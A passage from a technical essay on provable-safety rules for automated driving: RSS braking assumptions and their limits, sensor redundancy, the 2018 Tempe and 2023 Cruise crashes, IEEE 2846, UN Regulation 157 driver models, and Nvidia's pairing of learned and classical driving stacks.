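In the earlier example, a car at 25 m/s kept a gap of 61.6 metres because it expected to brake at 4 m/s² or more. The other values were a response time of half a second, an acceleration of 3 m/s² during it and a lead car braking at up to 8 m/s². Suppose the road allows only 3 m/s². At the end of the response time the car is doing 26.5 m/s and has 87.8 metres left before the point where the lead car has stopped. Its speed on arrival is

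$$\sqrt{26.5^2 - 2 \times 3 \times 87.8} \approx 13 \text{ m/s},$$

or 48 km/h. A gap of about 91 metres would have prevented the crash.

The formula leaves exactly enough room to stop, so a car that achieves only a fraction *k* of the expected braking hits at $\sqrt{1-k}$ of the speed it had when braking began. A 25% shortfall in braking therefore leaves half the speed. In this example, a 10% shortfall means an impact at 8.4 m/s, and even a 1% shortfall means one at 2.7 m/s. In the worst case that the formula describes, small errors in the braking parameter thus have disproportionately large effects on impact speed.

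That case requires the ego vehicle to be accelerating when the lead car brakes, and the lead car to brake at the full 8 m/s². If the ego vehicle merely holds its speed during the response time, the impact speed falls from 13 to about 10 m/s. On a dry road, the ego vehicle could also brake harder than 4 m/s², since that figure is a minimum. The proof fails on roads where the vehicle cannot brake at 4 m/s², which include a steep wet road according to the friction table.

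An error about the other driver's braking has a smaller effect here. If the lead car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the formula's limit of 8 m/s², a following car that does achieve its own 4 m/s² hits it at about 8 m/s.

### Why the car cannot assume the worst everywhere

By Koopman and colleagues' figures, a car travelling at 25 m/s would need a gap of more than half a kilometre if it always assumed the worst case, in which it is on ice and the lead car is on a good surface. At that spacing a motorway lane would carry fewer than 180 cars an hour, compared with about 1,350 at 61.6 metres. Other road users would move into the gap anyway, and the automated car would have to fall back each time.

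Weast (2020) argues in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* that a car required to guarantee it would never hit the vehicle ahead would have to keep enough distance to stop even if that vehicle could brake as hard as a racing car.

Engineers might prefer to use probabilities in the formula, for example by using the braking rate that the car achieves 99.9% of the time. Koopman and colleagues reject this because the result is no longer a proof. They object equally to calling such a figure the "worst case", which they think only hides the problem.

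They propose splitting the operational design domain (the conditions the car is designed for) into many small ones, called micro-operational design domains. One might cover flat, dry, divided highways at 54 to 56 miles per hour, and another any hill with possible ice. Within each domain, engineers set bounds on friction, slope and braking, prove a safe distance for those bounds, and can test the worst case on a track. While driving, the software estimates which domain applies and switches between them. If the car ends up outside all of them, it enters a defensive mode, which usually means stopping.

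Splitting conditions into separate cases is worthwhile only where it shortens the safe distance in a common situation, so engineers can group rare conditions together and make cautious assumptions about them. The car must also be able to tell the cases apart, and it may have to brake occasionally to find out how well its brakes work. Maps and forecasts help it switch between cases early, for instance before a bridge on a near-freezing day.

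The choice can also reflect how likely a child is to run out from behind a parked car. Koopman and colleagues would have the software assume a low risk in the middle of the night and a higher one with children nearby. If a ball rolls into the street, the car should slow right down. The car can also adjust these estimates using warnings from other vehicles or roadside equipment, without having to trust those warnings completely.

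This is a sensible way to organise the problem because it separates what is proved from what remains uncertain. The proof applies if the car has picked the right conditions, and whether it has is a matter of probability. A wrong pick has the same consequences as a wrong parameter. If a car selects "wet", with a minimum braking of 4 m/s², on a road that allows only 3 m/s², it can crash at 13 m/s, as in the earlier example.

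Switching can leave the car too close to the vehicle ahead, because a gap that is safe under one set of conditions may be unsafe under the next. If the minimum braking drops from 4 to 3 m/s², the safe gap in the example grows by 29 metres. A car driving 2 m/s slower than the traffic needs about 15 seconds to open up the extra distance, and neither proof covers it during that time. The car therefore has to anticipate the change, which it can do for a bridge on the map but not for a patch of ice or a spilled load. A complete guarantee would depend on the mathematics of these transitions, which Koopman and colleagues leave to future work. Standards bodies have since tried to agree on reasonable ranges for such values, but a car still has to judge which value applies to the road it is on.

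### When the response time varies

Even the response time, which seems the easiest parameter to determine because it depends on the car's own computers, can change during a drive. Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026) address this case in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*. Their test car at Ulm University can hand its trajectory planning to a nearby server over a 5G network, which saves computing power and energy on board, but sending the data takes time.

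They measured both delays in 500 runs by making a dummy object appear in front of a simulated car and timing the reaction. In 99% of cases, the local planner responded within 0.319 seconds and the remote one within 0.450 seconds. With the other values as before, the safe gap is about 53 metres for the local planner and 59 metres for the remote one, so the extra 0.13 seconds of delay adds about 6 metres.

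The extension adds a third state, "guarded", between safe and dangerous. The car is guarded when the gap is too short for the remote planner but long enough to switch back to the local one and respond. Switching takes 96 milliseconds, or 54 if the car has prepared for it. With preparation, the guarded zone in the example runs from roughly 56 to 59 metres. Inside that zone the remote planner keeps control while the local one starts running at a reduced rate. If the gap shrinks further, the local planner takes over and carries out the proper response.

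In simulation, the car used the remote planner less than under the two older schemes, but it also spent far less time in dangerous situations. In eight drives on public roads in Ulm, with a second car deliberately causing trouble, the guarded state prevented a needless switch seven times and prepared the car for a necessary one six times. Four times the situation changed directly from safe to dangerous, as it would when another car cuts in.

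The method handles a known change in the response time well, but the assumed time covers only 99% of planning cycles. At ten cycles a second, Dehler and colleagues report, the car exceeds it about once every ten seconds. They consider this acceptable because the next cycle follows a tenth of a second later and will very probably be fast enough. But if the local response takes 0.419 seconds instead of 0.319, and everything else is at its worst, the car hits the lead car at 6 m/s. They also note that dense traffic increases the delays, so the car is most likely to respond late when it has the most to react to.

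A simulated response also leaves things out. On the real car, the sensors and object detection had to do their work first, which raised the local figure by about 0.17 seconds. (The published values for the road tests are higher still, because the researchers added 0.3 seconds to provoke critical situations more easily.)

### Perception as the largest premise

A developer can allow for errors in the assumed braking, friction or delay by lengthening the safe gap. A longer gap can also cover some errors in measuring another vehicle. For example, if the car measures the lead car's speed as 25 m/s when it is 24, the calculated gap is 3 metres too short. But a longer gap does not help if the car fails to detect the lead car at all, because it then has no vehicle to keep a gap from.

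The designers of both rule sets add margins for errors that engineers can measure, such as sensor noise. Weast explains that RSS can add distance in case the sensors are slightly off. Nistér and colleagues let the outline that the Safety Force Field draws around a car include some empty space, and NVIDIA describes margins for delays and imperfections in the rest of the software. These methods set an upper bound on the error and plan for it. Koopman and colleagues point out, though, that even noise has some tiny probability of producing a run of wildly wrong readings. Engineers usually deal with this by averaging more samples, but a car that must react in half a second may not have time to collect them.

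Weast argues that a sensing failure matters only if it keeps the car from making a proper response. If the car fails to notice an object 50 metres off the road, the failure should not count, because RSS would not have required the car to do anything. The same goes for a detector that misses a car in one of 60 frames. There are far fewer relevant failures than an object-detection benchmark would suggest.

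Weast is less convincing on false alarms. He argues that a car that brakes for a phantom object causes discomfort but no crash, as long as the drivers behind keep a safe distance. According to his own paper, though, human drivers often follow too closely.

### Multiplying failure rates

For the failures that do matter, Weast proposes two separate sensing systems. One uses only cameras and the other only radar and lidar, and the car must be able to drive safely with either one alone. He calculates that if each system fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and they fail independently, both fail together only once in 100 million hours. The calculation treats each hour as a single trial in which a system either works or fails. A company can check a rate of once in 10,000 hours with 100 cars in a few months, but checking the combined rate directly would take far more driving.

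Weast overstates the distance a test would need to cover. He sets a goal of one relevant failure in 10 million hours and says that demonstrating it at 30 miles per hour would take 30 billion miles. But 10 million hours at that speed is 300 million miles, and Waymo's driverless fleet has already covered almost three quarters of that, though with changing software. He also describes the combined system as 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but his own figure of one human-caused injury accident in 50,000 hours makes it 2,000 times safer.

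The way a car combines its sensing systems also affects how often it brakes unnecessarily. If a car with two systems treats an object as real when either reports it, the car misses only objects that both systems miss, but it reacts to every false alarm from either. Requiring both systems to agree reduces false alarms but causes the car to miss more objects. The designers of RSS consider three systems and a majority vote, which keeps both kinds of error rare. In the table, each system misses a relevant object with probability *p* and reports a nonexistent one with probability *q*, and the failures are independent.

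| Rule | Missed object | Phantom object |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems, either one is enough | *p*² | about 2*q* |
| Two systems, both must agree | about 2*p* | *q*² |
| Three systems, majority | about 3*p*² | about 3*q*² |

Weast's calculation multiplies the failure rates of the two systems, which is valid only if they fail independently. If one in a hundred of the camera system's dangerous failures has a cause that also disables the radar and lidar, and each system fails once in 10,000 hours, both fail together about once in a million hours. That is a hundred times as often as Weast calculates, and ten times as often as his goal allows. To meet the goal, fewer than one in a thousand of the camera system's dangerous failures may have a shared cause.

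The test that makes the scheme attractive is too short to measure how often the two systems fail together. Each system would fail about once in 10,000 hours, which is too few failures to tell whether one in a hundred is shared or one in ten thousand. To find out, the company would have to drive until the two had failed together several times, which would take the enormous mileage the scheme was meant to avoid.

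The RSS designers allow two systems to fail together up to *c* times as often as independent ones would, for some modest constant *c*. They argue that different sensors fail in different ways. In bad weather, for instance, a camera may miss a car, while lidar may report objects that are not there because its light reflects off particles in the air. That is plausible for the sensors themselves, but if even one failure in a hundred is shared, *c* is already 100 in the example. The systems may also rely on the same map, clock or power supply. Their neural networks may have been trained on recordings of the same streets, labelled by the same people, which would make them likely to misidentify the same unfamiliar object.

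### Tempe, 2018

Two well-documented crashes illustrate such failures and the kind of information a checker might have received. Neither car is known to have used RSS or the Safety Force Field, so the crashes do not test those rules.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and its lidar soon afterwards. When the radar detected her, the car was more than 100 metres away, travelling at about 44 miles per hour. With half a second's delay and braking of 7 m/s², it could have stopped in less than 40 metres.

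The software switched back and forth between classifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Uber had not designed it to recognise pedestrians who were not near a crossing. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. At several points it treated her as stationary.

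RSS would have needed the pedestrian's position and speed. The position was roughly right, but the speed was often missing. For much of the time, a checker that read this object list would have found a stationary object in another lane with no sideways movement, and would not have flagged a problem. Weast suggests that a safety model can tolerate changing classifications if it assumes the reasonable worst case for anything the object might be. That might have helped here, since a pedestrian could be about to walk in any direction, but it works only if someone has programmed the car to consider that the object could be a pedestrian.

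The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had built in a one-second delay before any emergency reaction, to prevent violent braking for false alarms, and did not allow the software to brake at full force if braking could no longer prevent the collision. The software began to slow the car only 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, so that the two systems would not interfere. Uber relied on the human operator to step in, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's safety practices.

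Radar and lidar had both detected Herzberg, so the redundant sensors worked. The failure was in the software that combined and interpreted their data. Weast warns against this arrangement, in which all sensors feed a single system. A second, separate system would have helped only if its developers had not made the same assumption about where pedestrians walk.

### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but hit her, and she ended up underneath it. It stopped, then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

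Cruise commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, published in January 2024, which included a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent that explains the manoeuvre. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. It was programmed to clear the lane after a minor side impact, which is usually sensible, but the car should have stayed where it was after a frontal collision with a person. One camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs, and the software briefly detected them, but it neither classified nor tracked her.

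Here the fallback caused the additional harm. Pulling over would pass most checks for a fail-safe manoeuvre if the list of road users omitted the woman. The car was already stationary and should have stayed where it was. Choosing an acceptable fallback required a correct reading of what had just happened, so the fallback depended on perception just as the main system did.

Distance rules are of little use after a collision, because they determine how far apart two road users must stay, and the person under the car was already in contact with it.

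### Proof modulo assumptions

David Manheim, who writes on risk and AI policy, has defended the idea of provably safe cars against critics who think proofs are useless in the messy physical world. In his proposal, engineers start with a small, formally verified operating system, which rules out whole classes of software faults. They measure how often sensors and other hardware fail, as in any safety-critical industry, and use redundancy to make those failures rare. They then add formally proven driving rules. Manheim accepts that the result is conditional, since the proof shows only that the car will not crash in certain situations if Newtonian physics is true.

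Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher and emeritus professor at Oregon State University, replied that this is the standard approach in safety engineering and works well for *known* hazards. It relies on failure probabilities for components such as brakes and engines. Perception does not fit this approach because its errors depend on what the world contains. For the controller to be cautious at the right moments, the perception system must estimate its own uncertainty accurately. Dietterich considers this problem solved for random variation in familiar situations, but not for things unlike anything in the training data. A network can flag something as new only if its internal representation of the scene separates the new from the familiar, and he believes that no one can guarantee this.

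Prediction has the same problem, because limits on acceleration that are reasonable for cars may not hold for everything else a car encounters, such as toddlers, deer and kangaroos. New kinds of personal transport also keep coming to market, and their riders move in ways nobody has recorded. Dietterich concludes that "safety in an open world cannot be proved", since a proof would require a perfect account of what the system does not know.

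Dietterich supports the effort to remove vulnerabilities, but he suggested renaming the field "provable safety modulo assumptions". Researchers would state their assumptions and measure progress by how far they can reduce them. By that standard, the work on RSS has gone fairly well. The condition that the front car brakes harder was once buried in a proof, and developers can now remove it with a second formula. Koopman's small operating conditions replace one vague assumption about the road with many precise ones.

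The crashes fit the scheme less well. Before the Tempe crash, an engineer could have written down the assumption "the object list contains correct speeds" and tested it with people crossing at unexpected places. It is much harder to imagine anyone listing "the car knows whether there is a person underneath it" before October 2023. Dietterich's objection applies most strongly to assumptions like the second, because engineers can't weaken an assumption they haven't noticed they are making.

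Dietterich argues that a company has to keep working on safety after its cars are on the road. In *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025), he says it should look for anomalies, near misses, and occasions when a car has left its operational design domain. Each may expose a missing assumption, which engineers then address by changing the design. In his reply to Manheim, he drew on the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who found that complex systems tend to drift towards greater risk. The biggest threat is often budget cuts and turnover among the monitoring staff, which no proof about the car covers.

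## Agreed assumptions in IEEE 2846 and UN Regulation 157

Tyres and the road surface limit how hard the car ahead can brake, but most drivers hardly ever get near that limit, so it does not by itself determine how hard the ego vehicle should expect that car to brake. Assuming harder braking protects against rare hard stops but lengthens the gap every vehicle must keep. The table repeats the earlier Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) example (two cars at 25 m/s, the rear one braking at 4 m/s² or more) with three assumptions about the lead car's braking. The last column is for cars five metres long.

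| Assumed hardest braking of the lead car | Safe gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 48.6 m | 1,680 |
| 8 m/s² | 61.6 m | 1,350 |
| 10 m/s² | 69.4 m | 1,210 |

Lane capacity falls by more than a quarter from the first row to the last. An engineer can calculate each row, but physics can't determine which one to choose. The choice is a public decision because it weighs rare injuries against daily delays on behalf of everyone who uses the road. Germany has made such a decision, and its rules let an automated car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², according to an overview by IEEE (2022), the engineers' association that writes many technical standards.

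### What IEEE 2846 requires

IEEE published standard 2846 in April 2022. It covers "safety-related models", a broad term for any representation of safe driving behaviour that relies on assumptions about other road users. RSS, the Safety Force Field and the Munich group's reachable sets all fit that description. For each of a set of common situations, the standard lists the properties of other road users' motion for which a model must assume a limit. The draft in final balloting in January 2022 included these:

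| Situation | Limits the model must assume |
|---|---|
| Driving behind another road user | Their hardest braking |
| Driving next to another road user | Their highest sideways speed and acceleration, and their longest response time |
| Driving with someone behind | The follower's strongest acceleration, gentlest braking and longest response time |
| A pedestrian or cyclist crossing | Their highest speed, how quickly they can change direction, and their longest response time |

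Other situations involve oncoming traffic and junctions, with and without hidden road users. RSS already has a parameter for most of these limits. Its distance formula uses the first row for the car ahead and the third row for the car behind. But the standard does not prescribe the formula or any particular response by the ego vehicle. In 2020 the working group still planned to define an example model that conformed to the standard (IEEE, 2020). The published version has only non-binding examples, and a companion paper applies the assumptions to several formal models.

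A model has to allow for behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", which IEEE defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". This rules out assuming that no one ahead ever brakes harder than 3 m/s², because people measurably do. The definition is less helpful for setting an upper limit, since braking at 9 m/s² also has a measurable rate. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) uses a stricter definition, under which the likelihood of meeting a situation must exceed a threshold. The term can then be used in a calculation, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

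IEEE 2846 sets no mandatory values for the limits and no pass mark. It is meant to work for different technologies, operational design domains and regions, and one set of figures is unlikely to suit them all. The working group instead reviewed 30 documents on how road users move. The pedestrian speeds in its summary vary too widely for a value to be simply copied from the literature. One study of people crossing at junctions gives an average of 1.5 m/s, while another entry, for runners crossing illegally, gives a maximum of 12.4 m/s, about the top speed of the fastest sprinter on record. A car programmed to assume that everyone on the pavement might run that fast would barely move. The Munich experiments assumed 2 m/s.

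IEEE 2846 does not set numerical values, so it leaves open how much risk is acceptable. The January 2022 overview is therefore too generous in claiming that only this standard provides a framework for acceptable risk. The standard does make developers state their assumptions, which lets a regulator find the numbers and dispute them. According to the IEEE working group's web page, *WG*, errors in perception and prediction are outside the standard's scope, and compliance does not guarantee that the whole system is safe.

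The group has since written an amendment, 2846a, that covers more situations and more kinds of road user. IEEE (2026) listed it as newly published in May 2026, with the approved draft on sale and the final edition due that summer. A separate guide, IEEE 3321 (2024), explains how to choose values for a given context, update them as the situation changes, and check them by analysing the model's resulting behaviour. The guide does not prescribe the values either. The eight companies with active votes in the group now include Nvidia, Waymo and Zoox, but not Mobileye.

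### The cut-in rules in Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 contains numerical values and sets the conditions for approving automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways while a person stays ready to take over. The regulation came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. At first it covered speeds up to 60 km/h without lane changes, but amendments have extended it to higher speeds and lane changes.

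The text of UN Regulation 157 maintained by UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, includes a table of minimum following distances. At 60 km/h, a car must stay at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, behind the vehicle in front. From that distance, it must avoid a collision even if the vehicle in front brakes as hard as it can. If the vehicle in front brakes at 10 m/s² and the car takes half a second to respond, the car must then brake at about 4.3 m/s². The table therefore implies a minimum braking rate, although it lists only times and distances. Above 60 km/h, national rules on following distance apply.

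The hardest case is a slower vehicle that moves into the lane just ahead. The car must avoid a collision if the time to collision (how long the two would take to touch at their current speeds) satisfies

$$\text{TTC} > \frac{v_{rel}}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s},$$

where $v_{rel}$ is the difference in speed. The formula allows 0.35 seconds for the car to react and then assumes that it brakes at 6 m/s². The test applies at the moment when the other vehicle's front wheel is 30 centimetres past the lane marking, provided that its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

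If the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s and the other vehicle at 20 m/s, the regulation's limit is 1.18 seconds, so the ego vehicle must avoid a crash if the gap is more than 11.8 metres. With a response time of 0.75 seconds, an acceleration of 3 m/s² and both vehicles braking at 6 m/s², the RSS safe distance is 77 metres. The RSS distance is much longer because RSS allows for the other vehicle braking hard as soon as it has pulled in, while the regulation's formula assumes that it keeps its speed.

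For situations outside these formulas, the system must perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". An annex describes two simulated drivers that manufacturers and authorities may use as guidance. A crash counts as preventable if a simulated driver avoids it.

In the careful driver model, the driver notices a vehicle once it strays more than 37.5 centimetres from the centre of its lane. After a delay for perception and reaction, the driver brakes at up to 7.6 m/s², but only if the time to collision is below two seconds. The fuzzy safety model grades danger on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of treating a situation as either safe or unsafe. Braking starts gently when a conflict might develop and becomes harder as the danger grows.

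These numbers came out of negotiation. Documents listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* show that Japan proposed thresholds for the cut-in test in January 2020, and that trade associations for carmakers and parts suppliers responded to proposed braking limits. In July 2021 the same associations submitted a paper on "feasible decelerations" and another, also listed there, on their concerns about the proposed performance model.

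### Four models and 99 real cut-ins

The fuzzy model comes from researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Their paper *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022) compared it with RSS, the careful driver model and a simulated car that follows the regulation's cut-in formula. The researchers had a stake in the result because the fuzzy model was their own.

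They picked the 99 most severe cut-ins from drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. In each, the time to collision fell to five seconds or less. None ended in a crash, so a good benchmark should classify all 99 as preventable. They also ran each model on 243,897 pairs of vehicles in neighbouring lanes that never crossed the markings, to measure how often it would brake for no reason.

| Model | Cut-ins avoided | Needless braking in neighbouring lanes |
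|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy safety model | 99 (100%) | 15,782 (6.5%) |
| RSS | 99 (100%) | 786 (0.3%) |
| Careful driver model | 90 (91%) | 3 |
| Regulation's cut-in formula | 85 (86%) | 0 |

In the cases where the careful driver model and the cut-in formula failed, the real drivers never braked harder than 3 m/s², because they saw the cut-in coming and slowed down early. The two models brake only in an emergency, when even hard braking may be too late.

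The fuzzy model braked needlessly 20 times as often as RSS, but mostly gently, and its braking pattern resembled the recorded drivers'. In this simulation, RSS either did nothing or braked hard, and in one case it slowed the car by 25 m/s for a vehicle that stayed in its own lane. A driver behind would probably prefer the fuzzy model's frequent, gentle braking.

Mattas and colleagues also simulated cut-ins on a grid of speeds and distances. In some cases the ego vehicle crashed under RSS but not under the other models. In these crashes, the ego vehicle was much faster than the other vehicle, which was drifting slowly into its lane from just ahead. The ego vehicle would have passed at constant speed before their paths met, but RSS made it brake, which put it in the other vehicle's way. An RSS car on the road would not necessarily crash, because the fifth rule requires it to evade a crash if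 it can, and the simulation left out evasive steering.

### How the braking values affect the ranking

Mattas and colleagues did not rerun the comparison with a range of braking values. They argue that no choice of values would let the careful driver model or the cut-in formula anticipate, so the gap between those two and the anticipating models should remain. The ranking of RSS and the fuzzy model is less certain, because RSS could brake at up to 7.6 m/s² and the fuzzy model at only up to 6 m/s². This difference partly explains why RSS avoided some simulated crashes at slightly shorter distances.

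RSS did worse when the car ahead braked suddenly. The ego vehicle crashed in a few runs at very high speed because the lead car braked much harder than 6 m/s², the maximum the researchers had set in RSS. A higher limit would have prevented these crashes, but it would also have made the car react to more distant cut-ins, and needless braking would presumably have become more common. With the ego vehicle at 30 m/s and the other vehicle at 25 m/s, raising the limit from 6 to 10 m/s² lengthens the RSS distance from 58 to 79 metres.

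The fuzzy model is just as sensitive. Mattas and colleagues set its comfortable braking at 3 m/s², but *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the regulation's value as 4 m/s². For two cars at 25 m/s, that change alone reduces the distance at which the model can start braking from 82 metres to 56. The regulation's version should therefore have a lower rate of needless braking than the 6.5% in the table, but it also has less time to act early.

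### The benchmark drivers in near-crashes

Everyday traffic is a mild test for a model meant to identify which crashes a person could have prevented. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) used 38 near-crashes from a large American study of ordinary drivers. In each one, another vehicle cut in abruptly and the driver avoided it by braking. They reconstructed the events from video, removed the driver's braking and let each of the regulation's two simulated drivers take over. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

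The careful driver model braked in 34 events, typically half a second later than the real driver, and crashed in three. In all three, the other vehicle was moving sideways fast. The model's reaction delay is the same however abruptly another vehicle cuts in, whereas people react faster when the situation looks urgent. The drivers in the sample were probably not exceptionally skilled, and two thirds were under 35, which makes the result worse for a model meant to represent a competent and careful driver.

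The fuzzy model avoided every crash, but it typically braked 0.7 seconds before the real driver, and once it braked for a vehicle two lanes away. An overcautious benchmark can also make a regulation too strict. If the simulated driver slows down when another vehicle first drifts slightly, it may avoid a crash when that vehicle suddenly swerves a moment later, even if no human could have. The crash then counts as preventable, and an automated car could fail for not preventing it.

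The two studies also implemented the careful driver differently. Olleja and colleagues gave it 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk, while Mattas and colleagues had it wait until the other vehicle had moved another 72 centimetres sideways. The two delays are equal when the vehicle drifts at 1.8 m/s, but at 0.6 m/s the second grows to 1.2 seconds, which may explain some of that version's nine failures. *Improvement of Collision Avoidance in Cut-In Maneuvers Using Time-to-Collision Metrics* (2025) even describes the careful driver as highly cautious and prone to early braking. The near-crash data are better evidence on this point because they include what real drivers did in the same emergencies.

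### Fitting the values to human driving

A regulator could avoid some of the bargaining by taking the values from recorded traffic. Mattas and colleagues mention a study that calibrated RSS on 200 cut-ins recorded in Shanghai and found that drivers anticipate danger and act before it arrives. Mattas and colleagues did not calibrate the models to their own German data, partly because the data contain no crashes.

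A more basic problem with calibration is that a recorded gap does not show what the driver was assuming. The next table solves the RSS formula for the braking that drivers would have to expect of themselves for their gap to count as safe. The cars travel at 25 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds and an acceleration of 3 m/s² as before.

| Gap | Own braking, if the lead car brakes at up to 8 m/s² | Own braking, if it brakes at up to 6 m/s² | Cars per lane per hour |
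|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second (25 m) | 6.9 m/s² | 5.5 m/s² | 3,000 |
| 1.5 seconds (37.5 m) | 5.5 m/s² | 4.6 m/s² | 2,120 |
| 2 seconds (50 m) | 4.6 m/s² | 3.9 m/s² | 1,640 |

A one-second gap is consistent with a driver who expects the lead car to brake very hard and is ready to respond, with a more relaxed driver, and with a driver who is looking at the radio and has assumed nothing. An analyst therefore has to fix some of the values before the data can determine the rest.

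Fitting RSS values closely to recorded driving might not be desirable anyway. People who follow at one second mostly avoid collisions because the car ahead rarely brakes hard. If a regulator derived RSS values from these people, automated cars would use the road as efficiently as those drivers do, but the safety proof would hold only if the cars' brakes delivered 6.9 m/s² on whatever surface they were on. Recorded driving is a good guide to what others are likely to do, but a much weaker guide to what the ego vehicle should do.

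### Fixed numbers or values that depend on the road

With fixed values, an authority can put two manufacturers' cars through the same test and compare the results. It can also refuse approval without having to prove what was reasonable. But a fixed number is wrong on most roads most of the time. Mattas and colleagues warn that arbitrary requirements may turn a regulation into a "procrustean bed", with harmful side effects. They see the greatest risk in rules that dictate how a car must drive rather than which crashes it must avoid.

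IEEE's guide supports values that change with context, and Koopman's small operating conditions are a detailed version of that approach. The approach is hard to audit because an inspector has to check each value, the rule the car uses to select it, and whether the car recognised the context correctly at the time. After a crash, a manufacturer can also defend almost any value by pointing to some feature of the scene.

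Regulation 157 partly avoids the choice by using fixed driver models in the assessment and leaving manufacturers free to decide how to control the car. This seems the better arrangement, since it keeps assessments consistent while letting the car's control adapt. But an error in the driver models affects every approval that relies on them. The way testers describe a scenario in numbers also matters. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) used the same four models as Mattas and colleagues to show that it can affect some systems' results more than others'.

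### China's standard and the UN's newer rules

China has a standard built directly on RSS. The China ITS Industry Alliance, an industry association for intelligent transport, issued it, and it took effect in March 2020. Association standards are voluntary in China, so this one does not by itself make RSS a condition for putting a car on the road.

The UN is now working on a general regulation for automated driving systems and a parallel global technical regulation. A 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if an authority has already approved them under the general regulation. The agenda for the working group's December 2026 meeting in The Hague, also on GlobalAutoRegs, includes provisions on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. A proof based on RSS could be part of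 that evidence, alongside simulations, track tests and road records. The UN approach therefore appears to accept a formal model without requiring one, and it does not rely on a car's crash record alone.

In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed amending Regulation 157 to clarify that an active system must not cause "reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026). This wording still leaves open what to expect from other drivers. The proposal would also require manufacturers to report critical incidents to the approval authority. Those reports could show regulators how often other drivers exceed the assumed limits, information they lacked when they negotiated the first thresholds.

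## How Nvidia, Mobileye and Waymo combine rules with learned driving models

IEEE 2846 and Regulation 157 deal with what a car may assume about other drivers, but they don't specify how a developer should enforce a rule on a neural network that does most of the driving. Nvidia, Mobileye and Waymo have each described a way to do this. Almost everything known about their designs comes from the companies' own posts, slides and interviews, and outsiders have checked very little of it.

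### Two stacks in the Mercedes-Benz CLA

Nvidia's driving software, DRIVE AV, debuted in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. It contains two complete systems, each of which turns sensor data into a trajectory. Nvidia says an end-to-end model does the core driving in one of them. The other is of the older, modular kind, which Nvidia calls the classical stack and uses for redundancy and guardrails.

Xinzhou Wu, Nvidia's head of automotive, explains how the company combines an end-to-end model with a classical stack in The Verge's *Even Nvidia's head of automotive fights with Nvidia for compute* (2026). The model proposes a trajectory, the classical stack computes its own, and software in the car compares the two at every frame to make sure the model's trajectory is safe. Engineers can verify the classical stack component by component under ISO 26262, but they cannot verify the model this way. Wu adds that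 his team runs five million simulated tests a day on about ten new versions of the model. It helps that the checker stays the same across so many versions.

Sarah Tariq, Nvidia's vice president for autonomous driving software, gives a slightly different account in RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026). She says the car picks the safer and more comfortable of the two paths, usually the model's.

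Wu describes the arbiter as vetoing unsafe paths, while Tariq describes it as selecting between paths. A veto ignores comfort. If the arbiter instead scores both paths on safety and comfort together, a very smooth path could beat a slightly safer one, depending on the weights. Nvidia may well do both, first discarding unsafe paths and then choosing the more comfortable of those left. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that Jensen Huang listed a "policy and safety evaluator" as a separate part of the stack, which is consistent with this reading but doesn't prove it.

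Two trajectories can differ and both be safe. If a van is double-parked, for example, the model might steer around it while the classical planner stops behind it. An arbiter that rejected the model's path whenever the two differed would leave the car stuck behind the van, so presumably the classical stack checks the model's path against the obstacles it has detected itself. Nvidia's product pages describe neither this check nor what the car does when a path fails it. Nvidia claims that the classical stack reliably catches the model's mistakes, but cites no outside test of this.

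Nvidia's driving model may find a gap in the traffic and propose a right turn at a red light. If a sign forbids turning on red, the classical stack blocks the turn. The classical stack therefore enforces some traffic rules as well as avoiding collisions. This example comes from a test ride in San Francisco that Ksenia Se of the newsletter Turing Post took with Ali Kani, who runs Nvidia's automotive business.

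*Nvidia's head of autonomous driving opens up about his plan* (Hawkins, 2026) describes a drive during which Huang said Nvidia keeps explicit rules alongside Alpamayo, its newest driving model, because "we don't know what it can't do". He also called the combination unique, which Hawkins disputes because other developers pair neural networks with explicit rules too.

### Alpamayo and Halos

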